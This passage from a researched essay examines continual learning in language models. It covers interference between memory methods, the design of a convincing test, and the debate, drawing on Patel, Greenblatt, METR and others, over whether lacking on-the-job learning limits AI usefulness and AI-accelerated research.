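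### Where the parts get in each other's way

The methods do act on different parts of the system. Zhoubian and colleagues classify memory by its form, how it changes and how long it lasts, and call these dimensions "largely orthogonal". They also point to existing designs that use several update rules at once. So a developer can build nearly any combination of the methods.

The parts all contribute to the same answer. The model draws its answer y from π(y | x, φ, θ), where x is the request, φ is the notes and θ is the weights. Changing the weights changes how the model reads its notes, and changing the notes alters how the next training example updates the weights.

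Protecting old knowledge makes it harder to correct. Suppose a clinic has moved, and the replay data still contain its old address. If the old address counts λ times as much as the new one in training, the loss is

L = −ln p(new) − λ ln p(old)

When these are the only two answers, the loss is lowest at p(new) = 1/(1+λ). The model then gives the new address half the time with λ = 1 and 80% of the time with λ = 0.25. A frozen teacher that still gives the old address has a similar effect, which is consistent with *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, where distillation had trouble with outdated facts.

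When a fact such as an address changes, a developer could delete the old address from the replay data, which works if the developer can find every passage that depends on it. The developer could also keep changeable facts in notes and leave the weights unchanged. The old address then remains in the weights while the new one is in the notes, and the system has to select one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists this among the choices that existing hybrids leave open, along with when to move a memory into a more durable store.

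Notes can also become mismatched with the model that uses them. Tiwari and colleagues gave their trained model a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original one, and accuracy on HoVer-hard fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. Revising the prompts every 48 updates instead of every six lowered accuracy from 22.9% to 20.4%.

This conflict looks manageable for text. The mismatched prompt was still much better than the original one, with which the same model scored 11.6%. *When Memories Get Good*, an optimistic essay, suggests that each new model should begin by improving and compressing the notes it inherits. In its example, a model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, so it fills half a million-token window in 50 days. Its successor then shortens the notes and continues. A developer can't transfer adapters or saved caches to a new model as easily.

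Good notes can even prevent the weights from learning, because a group of attempts gives no signal when all of them succeed or all of them fail. If a model without notes solves a problem half the time, all eight attempts in a group get the same result less than 1% of the time. If notes raise its success rate to 95%, all eight get the same result 66% of the time. This could explain why the hybrid's weights scored 11.6% without the evolved prompt, while weights trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 16.4%.

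When a model almost always fails, however, notes help its weights learn. On an artificial path-finding task, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 updates. With GEPA's prompts, the model began to succeed after about 50 updates, which gave training some successes to reinforce.

A developer can restore the missing signal by hiding the notes from the student during training, as self-distillation and Cortex do. Tiwari and colleagues tried a simple version of this, but its accuracy levelled off below the hybrid's. They would also question whether there is a problem, because they think some task-specific knowledge belongs in the prompt, which is reasonable as long as the prompt is always there.

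Adapters trained separately can interfere when a developer merges them. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at 0, and must output 2 for the input (1,1) and 1 for the input (1,0). An adapter trained only on the first example is (1,1), and one trained only on the second is (1,0). The first adapter alone gives both correct answers. Both adapters raise the first weight by 1, so their sum, (2,1), raises it by 2 and gives 3 and 2, which are both wrong. Their average, (1, 0.5), gives 1.5 and 1, so only the second answer is correct.

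Real models show the same problem. In 2023 Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged eight image classifiers that averaged about 90% accuracy on their own tasks. Simply averaging the weights reduced accuracy to about 66%. Their method, TIES-Merging, discards small weight changes and averages only the remaining changes that move a weight in the same direction. It raised accuracy to about 74%. When they merged small added modules for eleven language tasks, accuracy fell less, from about 71% to 66%.

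The number of modules could grow quickly. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, describe methods that turn a document into an adapter in a single pass. The open problems they list include interference and how to design such memories together with in-context learning.

If the modules stay separate, a router has to choose between them at each step, and its errors accumulate. A router that picks the right module 95% of the time will pick correctly at all ten steps of a job only about 60% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

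There is less direct evidence on routing than on merging. In 2024, Peng Wang and colleagues made up to 3,000 corrections with WISE, an editing system that can spread them over several copies of a layer. It did better when the researchers specified which copy to use than when the system selected one automatically. A router could use several modules when the right one is uncertain. That would bring back some of the interference, though probably less than merging everything.

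Finally, consolidation can make mistakes permanent. Suppose an assistant moves 50 lessons a week from its notes into its weights, and 98% of them are correct. It still learns about 50 false lessons a year. Unlike a false note, a false lesson in the weights is hard to delete. As *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, nobody knows exactly where it is stored, and methods for making a model unlearn something are still immature. The model may also write new notes based on the error, which appear to confirm it.

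A careful system would wait before training on a lesson, check it against results and keep the original note. It could also put each week's lessons in a separate adapter, so that a bad adapter could be removed later. This would help keep errors from becoming permanent, but it is a reason not to merge adapters, and keeping them separate makes routing harder. Most of these conflicts have plausible remedies when considered one at a time, but it is uncertain whether the remedies can be combined.

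### What would count as a demonstration

A convincing test would use one system with the same settings throughout, as Rainbow did for its 57 games. The system would have to handle new domains, changed facts, slow drift and the effects of its own actions, mixed in one sequence without labels. Scoring each separately would prevent a large gain on one from hiding a loss on another. The test should also check unrelated abilities and refusals.

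The sequence would have to be long, because a test with three stages could easily miss the slow loss of plasticity that the *Nature* paper reports. Several hundred updates would be a reasonable minimum, which is fewer than Cursor could release in a year.

Every version of the system should get the same total amount of computation, including what it uses to write notes, generate replay data and run the finished model. Otherwise, a hybrid that makes twice as many attempts may do better only because of the extra attempts. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this in part by giving the fixed prompt as large an optimisation budget as the hybrid, and the hybrid kept its advantage.

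The researchers should then remove each part in turn and retrain the rest, since removing parts from a finished system without retraining gives a misleading answer. They should also remove parts in pairs to find any that do the same job. Notes, replay, adapters and updates to the main weights give 16 possible combinations, so running each three times would take 48 runs, which is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a leading one. The methods stacked in data-limited pretraining gave only about 60% of the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that the extra runs would be worthwhile.

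It would help to know why a part failed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests checking whether the system still has a memory, can find it, uses it and does better as a result. It also recommends running the same system with its memory reset, as Continual Learning Bench does. A hybrid with perfect storage but poor routing would pass the first check and fail the second.

The test would need many questions, because an interaction term combines the random error of four scores. If the errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of a single score. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each score and about 3.2 points for the interaction term. Detecting an interaction of 3 points with reasonable confidence would take about 4,400 questions. Giving every version the same questions would reduce that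 number somewhat.

To pass, the hybrid would have to beat the best smaller combination with the same resources and still be ahead at the end of the sequence. Its interaction term wouldn't need to be zero.

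## How much the gap limits what models can do

The value of a working hybrid depends on how much models lose without one. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks they lose a great deal. In his June essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he described the lack of continual learning as a main obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual job.

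Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked with his audience, but a model stayed at roughly the level it started from, however he changed its instructions. His argument has four premises:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they learn on the job.
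2. Context and notes can't give a model that kind of learning.
3. Retraining can't either, because someone would have to build a separate training setup for each small part of a job.
4. No fix is likely within a few years.

He concluded that if AI progress had stopped that June, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stalled, AI would be able to automate white-collar work within five years.

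Hardly anyone disputes that the gap exists, since a deployed model's weights don't retain what its users teach it. The claim that the gap limits economic use needs more evidence, and the claim that it blocks further progress in AI needs even more.

### Does valuable work depend on learning on the job?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job involves a hundred such judgements a day, many of them new. Training a model for each one would, Patel argues, cost more than it saved, whereas a person just learns to make them.

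Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to the June essay that models failed at most useful tasks for reasons other than a lack of continual learning. In software engineering, he said, they did worse than a person with three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at working on their own. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks without learning on the job, which supports his argument.

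People also report getting more out of models whose weights don't change. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, people estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its own staff, who knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains, gave the lowest ones.

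Revenue is harder to exaggerate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. If growth stayed close to the current rate, they would reach that level before 2030. Models that learned from their users might earn much more, though.

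Outside programming, many companies still use AI very little. Patel calls it "cope" to blame this on the slow spread of new technology. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into companies almost at once, and that a model as capable as a person would be even easier to take on because it could read a company's files in minutes.

But some companies have hardly tried AI. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted an estimate that only about half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI described Fortune 100 companies that had no coding agents, and a European logistics company blamed German works councils. Lack of learning can't have made AI fail at a company that never tried it. Patel could still answer that companies would adopt AI faster if it were really like an employee.

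The success of coding agents partly fits his argument. A program's code and tests contain much of what a newcomer needs to know, so a model can read it each time instead of remembering it. The same model would be at a greater disadvantage in an office where this knowledge is mostly not written down.

Zvi reports that the best model scored 12% on GDPx, a new test of agents in economically valuable fields. Low scores alone don't show how much the lack of continual learning limits models. An agent could fail a task because it lacks experience of the job, or because the task would be too hard for it even with that experience.

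### Could notes or retraining fill the gap?

Patel compares writing notes for a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Each student makes one attempt and has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker.

The comparison is unfair to models in two ways. A model can make many attempts within one session, as Patel acknowledges when he describes essay drafts that improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs. A model also isn't a beginner, so a closer comparison would be an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and gets a folder of notes from the previous player. The folder would cover most of the arrangements, but probably not details such as how the drummer slows down in the last chorus.

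Results from 2026 are also better than you would expect from the saxophone story. On ARC-AGI-3, models learned the rules of unfamiliar games in one session, and the best systems on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement from experience.

Patel's narrower complaint is better supported. He found that Claude Code often undid a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary didn't include the reason for it. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could rely only on its own notes, which is consistent with this.

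There is little direct evidence about agents that spend weeks in one job. The best-known trial is Anthropic's Project Vend from 2025, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could keep notes, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Newer Claude models did much better in a second phase later that year, but Anthropic had also given them better tools and procedures, so people had done some of the learning for them. One shop is weak evidence, and the first model is now old, but this is the kind of failure Patel has in mind.

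Greenblatt thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would have solved Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody offered an easy way to do this. Companies have since begun to offer one. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on Trajectory, an 18-person startup. Its customers connect an open-weight model to their work software, and the platform collects feedback and retrains the model automatically. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts and valuing companies.

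A business that reviews thousands of contracts can supply plenty of examples, but Patel has one podcast, and his preferences may change before he has produced enough feedback to train on. Greenblatt sees the difference between how people and models learn as one of degree. In his view, people at work also notice what went well and adjust, much as in reinforcement learning, but they judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each attempt. If so, improving existing methods might be enough, without a new principle of learning.

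Retraining is also getting better at adding facts. Researchers at Georgia Tech developed Synapse, which uses a second language model to write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about new events as fine-tuning data. They tested it on invented events dated 2030 to 2035, which no model could have read about. According to Inc. Russia, Gemma 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly with Synapse and 54% with an alternative method. Database lookup still worked better for exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed. The researchers have not tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news, and learning recent news doesn't teach a model a particular client's writing preferences.

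### How soon a fix might come

In June 2025, Patel saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models. He gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In his December essay, he predicted "significant progress" on continual learning by 2030 without reversing his earlier view. He expected other missing abilities to have become apparent by then.

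People at Anthropic were more hopeful. In August 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

The evidence up to December 2026 is mostly against Douglas. In October, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* still described the weights of released models as frozen, and said that AI companies had yet to ship models that update themselves. The writer thought that safety concerns were probably the only reason, but the weak results on long sequences and changed facts suggest that there are technical reasons too. Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so someone who counts learning within a session could say that he was partly right. Cursor also retrains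 a shared model every few hours. But an assistant still needs a note to remember a user's correction in later sessions.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the problem is important. In a November 2025 interview on Patel's podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this "very fundamental". If he is right, better storage won't be enough, because a model that learns too little from each experience will have little worth storing.

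Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding members, took a middle position in October 2025, telling Patel that the problems were "tractable, but they're still difficult" and that AGI was a decade away. Simon Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that Karpathy meant agents you could hire like "an employee or an intern". Karpathy gave the lack of continual learning as one of several reasons they couldn't yet do such work. He has also said that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving it, which is hard to convert into a date.

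Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed go further than Patel. In an October 2026 interview, they discussed their new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience instead of from people. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. For the same reason, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

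Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and he dislikes the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. He is confident that the ideas behind continual backpropagation can solve the problem of forgetting, but this is an expert's opinion that has not yet been demonstrated. Oak Lab has also not yet achieved its goal of a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts.

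Others doubt that AI needs a special solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free", according to the publication Transformer. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, disagrees, pointing out that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

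In reply to Patel's June essay, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027* gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected models to become superhuman programmers first and then speed up research on everything else, including learning. His prediction depends on models being able to speed up AI research before they can learn on the job.

### Progress with fixed weights

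The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its tasks can measure reliably.

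Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. The change seems to come from reasoning models, whose scores rise two to three times as fast as those of other models. These models learn to reason during training, before they are released, so this progress didn't require learning from use. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and years of experience at a company would give someone little advantage over a newcomer on them.

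Models also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use and held about fifteen interviews at the company between August and October. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

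The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

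METR is confident that the current acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and the causes add up, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Both figures are far above the estimated doubling in the pace of progress. Employees may overestimate how much the models help, or the models may speed up work that wasn't holding research back.

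Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's team still disagreed about how to interpret what it saw. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others develop AI faster.

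Even with these doubts, the study is good evidence that the gap has not stopped progress so far. No single Claude model had to learn lasting lessons from its work, because the researchers did so and built what they had learned into the next model. The study is much weaker evidence about the work Patel describes, because the index favours tasks whose answers a program or person can verify. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-specified tasks.

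### Can models without continual learning automate AI research?

In his December essay, Patel calls it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build a system that has it, which people have been trying to do for most of a century. He also argues that AI companies wouldn't pay for special training in web browsers and spreadsheets if they expected models to learn on the job soon.

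The argument about spending is weak, because training a model once to use a common tool is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers but says people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. The special training may also be profitable now, whatever a company expects for 2030.

Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks AI will probably automate its own research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. It would make up for learning less from each example by using far more data and computation. METR's results give him some support. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, though its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several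 times during the study.

Zvi also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. The extrapolation may not hold, because researchers probably handed over the easiest work first. METR heard that AI still contributed mainly by assisting people. By McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Those contributions may depend on judgement that researchers acquire over years of failed experiments. Models can read the records of those experiments, but nobody has shown that this gives them the same judgement.

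Closing the gap could matter a lot even if progress doesn't depend on it. Patel expects the value of models to jump suddenly once they can learn on the job, because copies in different jobs could pool what they learned, so that one system would in effect learn every job at once. This assumes that developers can combine the copies' experience without much loss. Copies can share notes easily, but merging separately trained weights still loses a good deal of accuracy. Greenblatt adds that if learning efficiently from each example takes a lot of computation, the increase in value could be much slower.
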